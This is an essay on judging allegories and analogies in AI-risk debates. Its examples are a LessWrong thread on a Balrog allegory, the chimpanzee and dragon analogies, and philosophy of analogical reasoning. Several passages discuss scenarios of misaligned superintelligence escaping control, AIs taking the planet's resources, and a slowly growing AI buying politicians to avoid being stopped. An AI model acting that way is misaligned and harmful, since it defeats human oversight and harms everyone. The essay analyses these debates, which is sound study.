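# Judging allegories in AI safety debates by their set-up or by their outcome

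## A dispute over an allegory, and the terms needed to judge it

An argument by analogy supports a claim about one case by pointing to a similar case. People who debate the risks of artificial intelligence rely heavily on such arguments, partly because the machines that worry them most don't exist yet. They compare advanced AI to the humans that evolution produced, pet chimpanzees, nuclear weapons and cigarettes. Some write allegories, which are invented stories whose characters and events stand for parts of the real case.

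People can judge a comparison like this by whether its premises and internal logic match the real case. They can also judge it by whether they find its conclusion welcome or believable, and it is easy to do this while sincerely thinking they are checking the premises and logic. In a 2017 argument over an allegory about dwarves, one forum commenter accused another of this confusion.

### The mithril story

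On 13 February 2017, James Miller posted "Allegory On AI Risk, Game Theory, and Mithril" on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Miller is a professor of economics at Smith College who works on game theory and future technology. The allegory's characters come from J. R. R. Tolkien's Middle-earth, where dwarves mine mithril, a light and very strong metal, and dig so deep that they disturb a Balrog, a demon of fire.

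The post is a dialogue in which Bifur turns down a well-paid job at Thorin's mining company because the digging may wake the Balrog, which may then destroy Middle-earth. Thorin grants this for the sake of argument but says Bifur should take the job anyway, because other dwarves will keep mining. Some don't believe in the Balrog, some assume that anything so powerful must be good, and more think the danger is hundreds or thousands of years off. Each miner also reckons, correctly, that his own digging is very unlikely to wake it. Cities need mithril for their armies, so even leaders who care about their people will want more. The rich dwarves have just started an "open Mithril mining initiative" (OpenAI was a little over a year old at the time), and a king who restricted mining would lose out to kings who didn't. Thorin also argues that the company will hire someone else if Bifur refuses, a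 claim about labour economics that needs its own check. Thorin concludes that Bifur may as well take the wage, and could even spend some of it on a wizard to work on a long-shot spell to control the Balrog.

The story ends there, without a Balrog appearing. Thorin grants the danger at the outset, so nothing that follows can be evidence for it. Miller argues only that if the danger were real, sensible and even kindly dwarves would keep digging. A reader could accept this and still think superintelligent AI is harmless or centuries away.

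### The all-seeing Eye

The commenters were more interested in what the Balrog would do once awake. One pointed out that Tolkien's Balrog ate only the local dwarves, went back to sleep, and was defeated by "a professional" the second time it came out. Another replied that this was a shallow Balrog, that the deeper ones are stronger and hungrier, and that the dwarves were now getting pretty deep. A third said that nobody ever meets the deep ones because an all-seeing Eye, which regards the world as its property, squashes each one that climbs out and starts to eat Middle-earth.

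A commenter called gjm then remarked that the story might have started to be less useful as an analogy for AI safety. A defender of the Eye asked whether that was because it hadn't gone the way gjm liked. gjm said no, and argued that there is no reason to expect anything like an Eye to squash a dangerous AI. The defender replied that the world has plenty of all-seeing superpowers with real and powerful security services, and that not everyone believes these would become helpless just because the opponent was a computer. The defender then wrote that the validity of an allegory "depends on the accuracy of the setup and rules ...", and complained that gjm had been happy to engage until the outcome was a surprise.

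The maxim is a good one, but gjm had already followed it. The objection that nothing real corresponds to the Eye is about who is in the story, and the answer "security services" proposes a real counterpart for that character. Both sides were therefore arguing about the set-up, whatever they felt about the ending. The charge of bad faith was also weak on its own terms, because the comment that drew it was gjm's first in the exchange, so there was no earlier, happier engagement to break off. Even if gjm did dislike the ending, that would not affect how able security services are to stop a rogue AI.

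Another reader, Val, doubted that states could stop an AI, given how badly they were handling a few million migrants. The defender thought border controls were rather effective, considering how many people would like to live in rich countries and don't. The defender added that the two failures differ in kind, because letting the wrong person in statistically has no great consequence. But that difference also weakens the first reply. If a single failure to contain an AI could mean losing everything, a respectable record at the border is little reassurance that states could contain one.

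A few comments later, the two sides found where they disagreed. gjm had assumed it was common ground that a superintelligence is not much of a threat if it grows slowly and visibly enough for governments to squash it. For gjm, the Balrog-like ones were those that emerge too quickly for that. The defender called this "the crux of the issue" and denied that it was common ground, at least outside the circle of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two of the best-known writers on AI risk. The defender said plenty of people doubted there would be a "hard takeoff", a jump from modest to overwhelming ability so fast that nobody has time to respond. gjm didn't think a hard takeoff was likely either, but replied that the Balrog stood for one.

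So the disagreement was about how fast a dangerous AI would emerge, though it had looked like a squabble over a happy ending. The Eye has a plausible counterpart, and belongs in the story, only if the AI emerges slowly rather than overnight. The two sides may have held similar views on how likely a fast emergence was, and part of their disagreement was over which scenario the story was about.

Speed may not settle the matter completely, though. Another commenter argued that a slow AI could also get past governments, by becoming too big to fail. The commenter said that the bank HSBC had laundered drug and terrorist money without any of its officials going to prison, and that an AI good at making money and buying politicians would have time to grow. In the story, the Eye squashes Balrogs because it sees them in time and wants to squash them. The HSBC example suggests that governments might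 see a dangerous AI in time but not want to stop it.

### A story built to reach its conclusion

A reader can add an Eye to an invented story, but not to the historical records of a real mine. If a reader can add a character to get a reassuring conclusion, though, the writer could have left one out to get an alarming one. A reader elsewhere in the same thread made this complaint about Miller, saying with some sarcasm that building an allegory to force a conclusion proves the conclusion holds in real life, because we all know the allegory must be correct. On this view, a convincing tale in which AI resembles a Balrog is no reason to think that AI actually resembles one.

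Miller, replying as a teacher, said the allegory was there "to communicate a set of my beliefs about AI." This is a fair answer, but it concedes a lot, because a story written to convey beliefs is not evidence for them. The beliefs need support from somewhere else. Another participant thought careful analogies had value but agreed that quietly treating fiction as evidence is dangerous.

Still, forcing a conclusion is not a fault in itself, since every proof in geometry does it. It becomes a problem when the writer stipulates something the other side disputes, and the remedy is to find that stipulation and examine it. Miller's dialogue stipulates the Balrog's existence openly, since Thorin says he is only granting it. Other assumptions are easier to miss. One reader noticed that the story works only if unmined bedrock holds Balrogs back. If soldiers in mithril armour can beat the weak ones,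 and the strong ones can dig through stone, then the best defence is to mine a lot of mithril and guard the mines well.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a harsher version of the complaint under *That Alien Message The Animation*, in a discussion of Yudkowsky's AI allegory "That Alien Message". The commenter contrasted people who carry a model they have tested against many stories with people who carry only "a little bag of stories" and act as if the nearest match were happening again. This is a good description of how analogies go wrong. It also suggests taking the model out of a story like Miller's and testing that.

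### Source, target, set-up, rules, outcome

The *source* of an analogy is the familiar, historical or invented case from which someone argues, here Miller's version of Middle-earth. The *target* is the case the analogy is meant to tell us about, here the development of advanced AI. One source can serve several targets. A reader thought the mithril story fit fossil fuels and climate change better, and Miller admitted that his son had said the same when proofreading it. Another reader couldn't see why it fit better, since the same game theory seemed to apply to both AI and climate change. That seems right for the miners and the kings, but the Balrog is less like climate change because it wakes suddenly, while warming is gradual.

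The *set-up* is who and what is in the source at the start, and what properties they have. In the mithril story there are dwarves who profit from digging, kings who compete, and a Balrog that may be near and may be able to destroy everything. The *rules* are the causes, incentives and constraints that determine what leads to what. For example, deeper digging makes waking the Balrog more likely, and a company that loses one recruit finds another. The *outcome* is how the source ends, and therefore what people conclude about the target. In Miller's version the mining continues, whether or not it should. In the version with the Eye the Balrog wakes and quickly dies, so one would conclude that existing powers can deal with a dangerous AI.

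Miller gave no key to the story, but most of the counterparts are easy to guess.

| In the story | In the debate about AI |
|---|---|
| Mithril | AI capabilities that bring profit and military strength |
| Miners such as Bifur | AI researchers |
| The open mining initiative | OpenAI |
| The dwarven kings | Governments |
| The wizard's control spell | Research on keeping AI under control |
| The Balrog | A superintelligent AI that escapes control; for gjm, one that emerges too fast to stop |
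| The all-seeing Eye (a reader's addition) | For gjm, nothing; for the Eye's defender, state security services |

The Eye's defender and gjm disagreed only about the last two rows. The Eye adds a character to the set-up, along with a rule that a Balrog that wakes gets squashed. The new outcome follows from these two changes, so anyone who rejects it has a specific change to dispute.

### What "valid" can mean here

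Behind stories like this there is a common form of argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets it out roughly as follows, with S for the source, T for the target and Q for the feature that someone wants to carry across:

1. S resembles T in certain known respects.
2. S has a further feature Q.
3. So T probably has Q too, or something like it.

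"Probably" has to be read loosely, as meaning that the conclusion gets some support. In the mithril story, the resemblance is that competing producers in both cases want a valuable thing whose pursuit may endanger everybody, and Q is that they don't stop. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses much the same schema to argue that cigarettes may do more harm than good and governments regulate them, AI is like cigarettes in the relevant ways, and so governments should regulate AI. An opponent can attack the assumptions about cigarettes, the likeness, or the conclusion itself. According to the post, most disputes are over the likeness, which is where gjm and the Eye's defender ended up.

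In logic, an argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines it. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. The form above is not valid, as two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the earth does, turn on an axis, and in several cases have moons, and concluded that they might well have living inhabitants. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a synthetic compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine, and guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects as well. Meperidine proved to be an effective painkiller, but no lander has found inhabitants on Mars. Both arguments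 have the same form and true premises, so the form can't guarantee the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports that nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for valid analogical inference, and that there isn't even a plausible candidate.

Adding a general premise can make an argument by analogy deductively valid. Aristotle gives the example of an argument that it would be evil for Athens to fight its neighbour Thebes, because the Thebans' war against their own neighbours, the Phocians, was evil. If the premise "war against neighbours is evil" is added, the conclusion about Athens follows with certainty. All the doubt is then about the added premise, which one war only weakly supports.

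The Eye's defender used "validity" of an allegory in the loose, everyday sense, in which a valid analogy is just a good one. Strict validity doesn't depend on accuracy, since an argument about dwarves can be valid even if every premise is false. The maxim requires the set-up and rules to be true of the real case, which is closer to what logicians call soundness. Logic does give the maxim some support on the outcome. According to a textbook from the CAUL OER Collective, the truth or falsity of a conclusion usually doesn't show whether the argument is valid. The one exception is a deductive argument with true premises and a false conclusion, which must be invalid. That exception is a first sign that "not the outcome" is a little too strong.

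The maxim does suggest an order of work. The first step is to write out the story's argument, including its general premise. The next is to check whether the source and target are alike in the respects that the outcome depends on, and to work out what follows from the story's rules, with numbers if possible, because confident dialogue can hide bad arithmetic. Only then should the conclusion be considered. It can sometimes count for or against an analogy, but it also biases people's judgement of arguments, an effect that psychologists have measured. Rival analogies that support different conclusions then need comparing, and the last step is to ask how much even a good analogy can support a claim that nobody can test yet. The comparison between AI and human evolution is a suitable test of the whole procedure because its source is history, so no commenter can add an Eye to it.

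## Writing out the argument that a story makes

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had asked for mental pictures that help people reason about AI, and she passed on one from a podcast about art. The animal "could just tear off your face when it's an adult," even if it is charming when young and its owners raise it as well as anyone could.

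Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, objected in 2024 to using this comparison as evidence that misalignment is likely. (An AI is misaligned if it ends up with goals its makers didn't intend.) Barnett accepted that the chimpanzee shows misalignment is possible, but suspected that Cotra had passed over the golden retriever because it suggests misalignment is unlikely. The same analogy can support one claim but not another, so the first step in judging an analogy is to find out which claim someone is using it to support.

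### Four uses of an analogy

The least demanding use of a story is to explain an idea. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, wrote in 1953 that America and the Soviet Union were like two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. The columnist Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, reused the scorpions in September 2026 for companies and countries that would all be safer if they slowed AI down but can't trust each other to do it. The comparison only has to fit in the respect that it explains, so other differences between scorpions and AI companies don't count against it. Waller writes in *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies* that figurative analogies may make something clearer but don't argue for anything.

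An explanation can still fail if it uses the wrong game. Kluth pairs the scorpions with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game theory problem in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Kluth then suggests that Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, may be closer to the AI race. The incentives differ because in Chicken, a driver who is sure the other won't swerve does best to swerve. A reader who learned about the AI race through the wrong game would misunderstand what one side should do when the other keeps going.

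A second use is to show that something is possible, and one real case can be enough to do that. Suppose a developer says that an AI trained on kind and helpful examples is bound to turn out kind and helpful, because anything raised with enough care turns out safe. A single attack by a well-treated pet chimpanzee refutes that general claim, though the developer may have a better reason for the claim about AI. The developer now has to give that reason and explain what makes an AI safer to raise than a chimpanzee.

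Showing that a danger deserves investigation takes more than showing that it's possible, since almost anything is possible and nobody has time to study all of it. Existing knowledge should leave some way for the danger to come about, and the stakes should be high enough to justify the effort of checking. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* gives an example from 1942, when scientists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others worked out whether such a reaction could release energy faster than the air would carry it away, and found that it couldn't. They were right to check, even though the danger turned out not to exist. The S-shaped mouse tails that led Schaumann to meperidine met the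 same standard, because they were a good reason to test the drug, though not to prescribe it.

The article also warns that we can learn little about an outcome's probability from its severity. Almost any sacrifice looks acceptable if it might prevent human extinction. Someone who has shown only that a danger deserves investigation has justified the effort of investigating it, which for the 1942 physicists meant some calculation. They would have needed a stronger argument to justify stopping the whole project.

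The most demanding use of a story is to show that something is probable. The single attack in Cotra's chimpanzee story isn't enough for this. We would need to know how often well-raised chimpanzees become dangerous, what makes them dangerous, and whether AI systems share that cause. Even if every well-raised chimpanzee attacked someone, that would only show what chimpanzees are like, and other animals, such as dogs, behave differently.

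People don't always say which of these they are doing, and may not have decided. Cotra was careful to say "could", which commits a speaker only to a possibility. But Wiblin had asked for pictures to reason with, and a listener who reasons with a picture of a mauling may well come to expect one. Barnett complained mainly that AI analogies leave people with a detailed and false picture of how AI will behave, even when the speaker never asserted it. The simplest remedy is to ask the speaker. Someone who answers "I only meant that it could happen" has made a reasonable claim, but can't then use the chimpanzee as a reason to think it will.

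Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought that Barnett was criticising the wrong thing. He argued that future AI is like aliens in some ways and very different from them in others, and that the same is true of its likeness to domesticated animals and today's language models. So it makes no sense to ask whether aliens are a good comparison without saying what the comparison is for. Byrnes noted that a physics textbook compares electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and that another participant had just compared language models to mattresses. Replying that nobody can sleep on a language model would be annoying and beside the point. Byrnes also complained that Barnett had listed ten analogies without their context, so readers couldn't tell whether they were used well.

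Barnett granted most of this, but said that on LessWrong the comparison with domesticated animals met far more resistance than the comparison with aliens, which nobody has observed. If so, readers there were being unfair, and Byrnes's rule would also help with that by making them say which point they reject. Barnett's verdict on the chimpanzee fits the rule too, since Barnett accepts the comparison for one point and rejects it for another.

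### Turning the story into premises

Once the claim is clear, the second step is to restate the story as numbered premises and a conclusion. The philosopher of science Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that this keeps everything that bears on whether the conclusion is true, though some people may feel that it loses what is good about a story.

Norton writes about thought experiments in science, in which someone imagines a situation and works out what would happen in it. It is puzzling that people can learn about the world this way, without observing it. Norton's answer is that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in picturesque form. Pure thought can't produce new knowledge of nature, but it can transform what people already know, including things they may never have put into words. Norton therefore holds that anyone can reconstruct a thought experiment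 as an argument from stated or unstated assumptions, and that its conclusion deserves only as much belief as the reconstructed argument can justify. He also holds that working through a thought experiment just is working through an argument, but that is partly a claim about psychology, and readers can judge a story without accepting it.

One of Norton's examples comes from Einstein, who in 1912 imagined measuring a spinning disk with short rods. According to special relativity, a moving rod shrinks along its direction of motion but not across it. Rods laid from the centre to the edge move sideways, so they keep their length. Rods laid around the rim move lengthwise, so they shrink, and it takes more of them to go all the way round. The measured circumference is then more than π times the diameter, so the geometry of the spinning disk isn't Euclidean. Norton rewrites this as four premises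 and two conclusions, and the result barely differs from the story. It gets its information about the world from relativity, which is in the premises. It leaves out what the rods are made of, because the conclusions don't depend on that.

Writing a story out as an argument is most useful when two stories disagree. In 1919 Joseph Petzold suggested to Einstein that the disk was really a nest of rings. He argued that each ring shrinks around its rim but not across, so the circumference should be *less* than π times the diameter. Norton insists that when two arguments conflict like this, someone has to find the false premise or bad step in one of them, even if we already know from elsewhere which answer is wrong. Petzold's argument fails because Euclid's geometry still holds for an observer who isn't spinning, so a ring can't get shorter around while staying just as wide. It has to stretch instead.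 The mithril stories with and without the Eye conflict in the same way, and the premise to check is that something will squash the Balrog.

The philosopher Tamar Gendler objects that thought experiments can make people reorganise the concepts they think with in a way that arguments can't. In her example, from Galileo, followers of Aristotle believe that heavy things fall faster than light ones, and also that a heavy and a light body tied together would fall at some speed in between. But the tied pair is heavier than either body, so it should fall fastest. Accepting that all bodies fall at the same speed removes the contradiction. Gendler thinks readers reach this conclusion by taking part in the story and asking themselves what they would expect to see.

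Norton replies that arguments change people's concepts all the time. Bertrand Russell showed by argument alone that not every property defines a set, because the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves would both be and not be a member of itself. Norton concedes that a contradiction only shows that some assumption is false, and that the way someone tells a story may affect which assumption readers drop. But he doesn't see why this should make them any more likely to end up with the truth. This seems right, and it matters more for allegories than for physics. Miller's dialogue leads readers to give up the idea that sensible dwarves would stop digging, but not to ask whether the kings could sign a treaty.

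### The dragons that grow slowly

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. To answer the objection that AI may improve slowly, the book's online supplement uses an analogy about someone who tries to enslave unfriendly dragons. How fast the dragons grew up wouldn't much matter, because once mature they would "look at each other and nod and then roast you." *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes this passage to attack it.

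The analogy bears directly on gjm's assumption, in the mithril thread, that slow growth would give governments time to act. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. When fully grown, the dragons are unfriendly to their keeper.
2. When fully grown, they can act together and are strong enough to kill the keeper.
3. Unfriendly dragons that can kill someone who is trying to enslave them will do so.
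4. Premises 1 to 3 are true however long the dragons take to grow.
5. So however long the dragons take to grow, they kill their keeper.

The argument is valid in the strict sense, but its fourth premise is easy to miss in the story. If slow growth gave the keeper time to tame the dragons, premise 1 might be false of slow dragons while still being true of fast ones. The same would apply to premise 2 if slow growth gave the keeper time to build a fireproof house. In the supplement's wording, the dragons are unfriendly from the start and stay that way, so a reader never sees the keeper try anything.

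The supplement also has a version without dragons, on a page called *What if AI is developed only slowly*. Its predictions are "about endpoints, not pathways", which amounts to premise 4. In this version, AI keeps improving, humans can't improve themselves indefinitely to keep up, and so AIs gain more and more power. At some point a collection of them could take the planet's resources, and the future then goes badly unless some part of that collection deeply cares about happy, healthy, free people. This gives a reason for premise 2 that the dragon story doesn't. It also replaces premise 1 with a weaker premise, because the AIs only have to lack the right kind of care and don't have to be hostile. A person could reasonably believe that AIs will lack this care and still think hostile dragons are a poor picture of them.

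Barnett and colleagues reject premise 4. In their view slow development is exactly what lets people find faults and fix them, as engineers did with cars and planes. They say that language models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released each one, saw what went wrong and patched it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that a friendly chatbot is much evidence of a friendly AI, since its makers trained it over and over until it talked that way. (Barnett and colleagues regard this as a way of making the theory unfalsifiable.)

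Barnett and colleagues then tell their own story, in which people engineer their children to be more intelligent, generation after generation, until the enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else. They say it would be wrong to claim that we had only one try at making this safe, because the enhanced humans would pass through many intermediate stages at which we could see problems and adjust. The two stories are the kind of pair that interests Norton, since in both something grows slowly until it is stronger than the people who raised it, yet they end in opposite ways. Written out as arguments, they have different premises. In the dragon story, faults don't show while there is still time to correct them, or correction fails. In the story about enhanced humans, faults show early and correction works.

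### What an invented source can support

Barnett and colleagues object that since dragons don't exist, we have no basis for knowing whether the speed at which they mature affects how safe anyone can make them. They have the same complaint about much of the book. In the chapter that makes the main case for misalignment, they find about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, over 1,400 words about an invented AI company, and effectively no empirical research.

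Yudkowsky himself warned against generalising from fictional evidence in a 2007 essay. People who bring up the *Terminator* films in AI discussions know that the films are fiction, but they may still reason as if the films were a past case to learn from. The screenwriters chose the films' events to make a good film, so those events aren't a sample of how things turn out. A writer also chose to have the dragons nod to each other, so their nodding isn't evidence of how things turn out either.

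But if every argument from an invented case were worthless, the one about enhanced humans would be too, since they don't exist either and nobody has watched them pass through intermediate stages. So invented cases must have some use, and the philosopher Trudy Govier has a good account of it.

Govier (1989), in *Analogies and Missing Premises*, separates inductive analogies from what she calls a priori analogies. An inductive analogy predicts something about one case from what people have observed in another, as Schaumann did with morphine and meperidine, so the source has to be real. An a priori analogy concerns whether two cases should be judged the same way. In *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument*, she suggests that a question is a priori if it depends on concepts, criteria, meaning and significance. Suppose a man thinks it is fine to read his wife's email, and she asks whether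 it would be fine for her to open his letters. If he says it wouldn't, he has to point to a relevant difference or change his mind about the email, even if she has never opened his letters and he has never received any.

Freeman (2013), in *Govier's A Priori Analogy and Ground Adequacy*, sets out Govier's schema, in which the source and the target share features x, y and z, the source is W, and so the target is W. Freeman would add "other things being equal". Reid's argument that other planets are inhabited has nearly the same form. But in an a priori analogy, according to the abstract of Freeman's article, W clearly follows from x, y and z, and someone can see this by thinking about an imaginary case. Thinking about a planet that has moons and turns on an axis can't show that it is inhabited.

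Philosophers disagree about whether to rewrite these arguments as deductive ones. Waller thinks they are best understood as deductive, while Govier resists adding an unstated general premise to make them so. Her caution is reasonable, because the husband may be surer that letters and email should be treated alike than of any general rule about privacy. For an allegory about AI, trying to write down the general premise is usually still worthwhile, because if nobody can find one that both sides accept, they have at least found what they disagree about.

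The dragons work quite well as an a priori analogy. Suppose someone says that AI will be safe because it will develop gradually. That person presumably wouldn't feel safe with unfriendly dragons just because they grew gradually. So gradual development isn't enough by itself, and the person has to say what people will do with the extra time. This argument doesn't depend on any facts about dragons, so it doesn't matter that they don't exist. Barnett and colleagues do say what people will do with the time, and they call this the more important point. They are right, because the dragon story gives no reason to think that finding and fixing faults won't work.

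An imaginary case can still contain unnoticed factual assumptions, and the third premise about the dragons contains one. It seems obvious that a strong creature will kill someone who tries to enslave it because of what readers know about people and animals, which Norton would call tacit knowledge. This may or may not be true of an AI, and calling the creature a dragon makes the assumption harder to notice.

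How much it matters that an analogy's source is fiction depends on how the analogy is used. It hardly matters when the analogy is used to explain an idea. Oppenheimer could compare the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle without having seen scorpions in a bottle.

An invented case can only partly show that something is possible. It can show that one thing doesn't guarantee another, as the dragons do for slow growth and safety. But it can't show that its events could really happen, as a real case like the chimpanzee's can. Norton gives an example of how easily a story can arrive at something impossible. A helicopter rotor that pushes down a mass *m* of air each second at speed *v* produces a lift of *mv*. If its radius is doubled and its speed of rotation halved, it sweeps four times the area and moves 2*m* of air each second at *v*/2, so the lift is still *mv*.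 Someone who imagines repeating this forever ends up with an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn but still produces the full lift. Yet a rotor that doesn't turn produces no lift at any size. The arithmetic is correct at each doubling, but what is true of every finite rotor needn't be true of an infinite one.

An invented case can also suggest what to investigate. Together, the cases of the dragons and the enhanced humans suggest finding out whether an AI's faults show up while people can still correct them. Researchers have to use facts about AI to judge whether this is worth the effort, just as the physicists of 1942 had to use what they knew about nuclear reactions.

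An invented case can't show that anything is probable, because its author decided how often things go wrong in it, usually by having them go wrong once. Good evidence that AI systems hide their faults until it is too late would make the supplement's conclusion more probable, but it would do so even if the story about dragons had never been written.

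## Checking whether the similarities are the relevant ones

Once someone has written an analogy out as premises, they usually need to work hardest on the premise that the source and target are alike. Any two things are alike in some ways and different in others, so an obvious way to decide whether they are alike enough is to count the similarities and differences. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed a rule for doing this.

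### Why counting doesn't work

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill thought that if two things share nine of their ten known properties, there is a 0.9 chance that the second has any further property of the first, provided we already know a lot about both. The rule suits a botanist with a newly discovered plant, because botanists know so much about plants. Mill rejected Reid's argument for life on other planets because people knew so few of the properties that might matter.

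In 1956 Roy Harrod put the idea in a more mathematical form. He treated the known properties of the source as a random sample of all its properties. If the target shares most of the properties in the sample, it probably shares most of the others too.

But nobody can say how many similarities and differences there are. Suppose the earth and Mars agree in orbiting the sun, turning on an axis and having gravity, and differ in that Mars is much colder. That is three agreements out of four, so Mill's rule gives 0.75. Someone who wants a higher figure can replace "turns on an axis" with "has days", "has nights", "has sunrises" and "has sunsets". That gives six agreements out of seven, or about 0.86, though nothing about Mars has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the counting problem.

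The similarities people list aren't a random sample either. Someone arguing for an analogy looks for similarities, while a critic looks for differences. Even a neutral person's list may lean towards similarities, because they are often what brought the comparison to mind. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which participants who had seen popular films such as *Jurassic Park* had to come up with a persuasive analogy for a new situation. The situation matched one of the films in its underlying structure. When it also resembled that film on the surface, 70% of participants used the film, compared with only 30% when it didn't. So a comparison that comes to mind easily will tend to have many surface similarities, and counting them afterwards adds little support for it.

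Even an honest, complete count of the similarities wouldn't help, as an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows. He compares swans with line segments, letting "has the same colour as" correspond to "has the same length as". The two relations have the same logical properties. For instance, everything has the same colour as itself, and if one swan matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to take this as even slight evidence that lines of the same length do too.

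The computer scientists Todd Davies and Stuart Russell have an example that I think no way of counting can survive.

 

In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, Davies and Russell imagine someone who has looked closely at a single red robin. This person can reasonably expect the next red robin to have legs longer than its beak too, but it would be silly to expect the same scratch on its beak. Both predictions rest on the same similarity, that both birds are red robins, so no measure of similarity could show why one prediction is good and the other bad. The difference must lie in how the similarity is connected to the trait being predicted.

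### Likenesses across, causes down

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse found a simple way to display that connection in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*. She put the source and target in two columns. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, which someone might draw up when wondering whether there are humans on the moon:

| Earth | Moon |
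|---|---|
| Spherical | Spherical |
| Atmosphere | No atmosphere |
| Humans | ? |

Hesse called the relations across a row *horizontal*. They are the likenesses and differences between the two cases. The *vertical* relations run down a column, hold within one case and are usually causal. In the left-hand column, humans depend on the earth's atmosphere because they have to breathe, and they depend much less on its roundness. Someone could add rows for being rocky, being sunlit and having gravity, and the moon would match the earth in all of them but still have no air.

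The economist John Maynard Keynes had already named the rows in 1921. The *positive analogy* is the set of known similarities, here the round shape, and the *negative analogy* is the set of known differences, here the atmosphere. The *neutral analogy* is the set of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. The feature that someone wants to infer in the target always starts in the neutral analogy.

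A similarity between two cases can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. But cold makes life harder, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the Antarctic microbes are stronger evidence for life on ancient Mars than for life there now.

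Hesse required three things of a good analogy. The source and target must share observable features, the features within each must be causally related, and no essential feature of the source may be known to be missing from the target. All three requirements are a little too strict. The first rules out analogies in mathematics, where there is nothing to observe. The second would have ruled out Benjamin Franklin's prediction of 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they attracted "electrical fluid" in the laboratory. Franklin listed twelve features that lightning and electrical fluid shared, including their colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell, but he knew of no causal link between these features and an attraction to points.

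The twelve similarities on Franklin's list seem to have mattered because together they suggested that lightning and the electrical fluid in the laboratory were the same substance, not because there were so many of them. If the two were the same, lightning would be attracted to points too. Franklin still wanted someone to test this by experiment.

Hesse's third requirement depends on what counts as "essential", which varies with the conclusion. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid flows, and early physicists inferred that its total amount, like a fluid's, never changes. By the mid-nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work. Hesse held that the analogy then became unacceptable. But heat spreading along a metal bar does almost no work, so the comparison with a fluid is still useful for estimating how fast the far end warms up, though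 not for analyzing a steam engine, which turns some of its heat into motion.

### The rectangle and the box

Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, built on Hesse's table but made the judgement of an analogy depend on the conclusion drawn from it. His *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020) sets out two tests. The first, *prior association*, requires a clearly stated link, within the source, between the features that the two cases share and the feature that someone wants to carry across. The link can be a cause, an explanation, a proof or a statistical pattern. The second, *potential for generalisation*, requires that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of link could hold in the target.

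Bartha's example comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one might guess that of all boxes with a given total edge length, the cube has the largest volume.

The prior association here is the proof for rectangles. If the sides are *x* and *y* and the perimeter is fixed, then *x* + *y* equals a constant *c*, and the area is *x*(*c* − *x*). The slope of the area with respect to *x* is *c* − 2*x*, which is positive while *x* is less than *c*/2 and negative after that. So the area is largest when *x* is *c*/2, which means *y* is also *c*/2 and the rectangle is a square.

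The second test requires going through what the proof uses and looking for each item in three dimensions.

| What the proof for the rectangle uses | Counterpart for the box |
|---|---|
| The area is *xy* | The volume is *xyz* |
| The perimeter is 2(*x* + *y*) | The total edge length is 4(*x* + *y* + *z*) |
| The perimeter stays fixed | The total edge length stays fixed |
| A slope test finds the maximum when one length can vary | A similar test works when two lengths can vary |

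Everything the proof uses about rectangles has a counterpart in boxes, so the guess about the cube is a good one. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways (a box has six faces, for example), but the proof doesn't depend on those differences.

In this case we can also check the answer. If *x* + *y* + *z* = *c*, the volume is *xy*(*c* − *x* − *y*). For a box with positive sides, the slopes of the volume in the *x* and *y* directions are both zero only when *x*, *y* and *z* are each *c*/3. If the sides add up to 12, for example, a 4 × 4 × 4 cube has a volume of 64, a 3 × 4 × 5 box has 60, and a 2 × 4 × 6 box has 48.

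Choosing the counterparts takes judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the same example with a fixed surface area instead of a fixed edge length, and either is a reasonable counterpart to a perimeter. The cube has the largest volume in both versions, but the second needs its own check. (The areas of three adjoining faces, *xy*, *yz* and *zx*, have a fixed sum, and their product is the square of the volume. Three positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal.) In a debate about AI, two people who choose different counterparts may get different answers even if both reason correctly from there.

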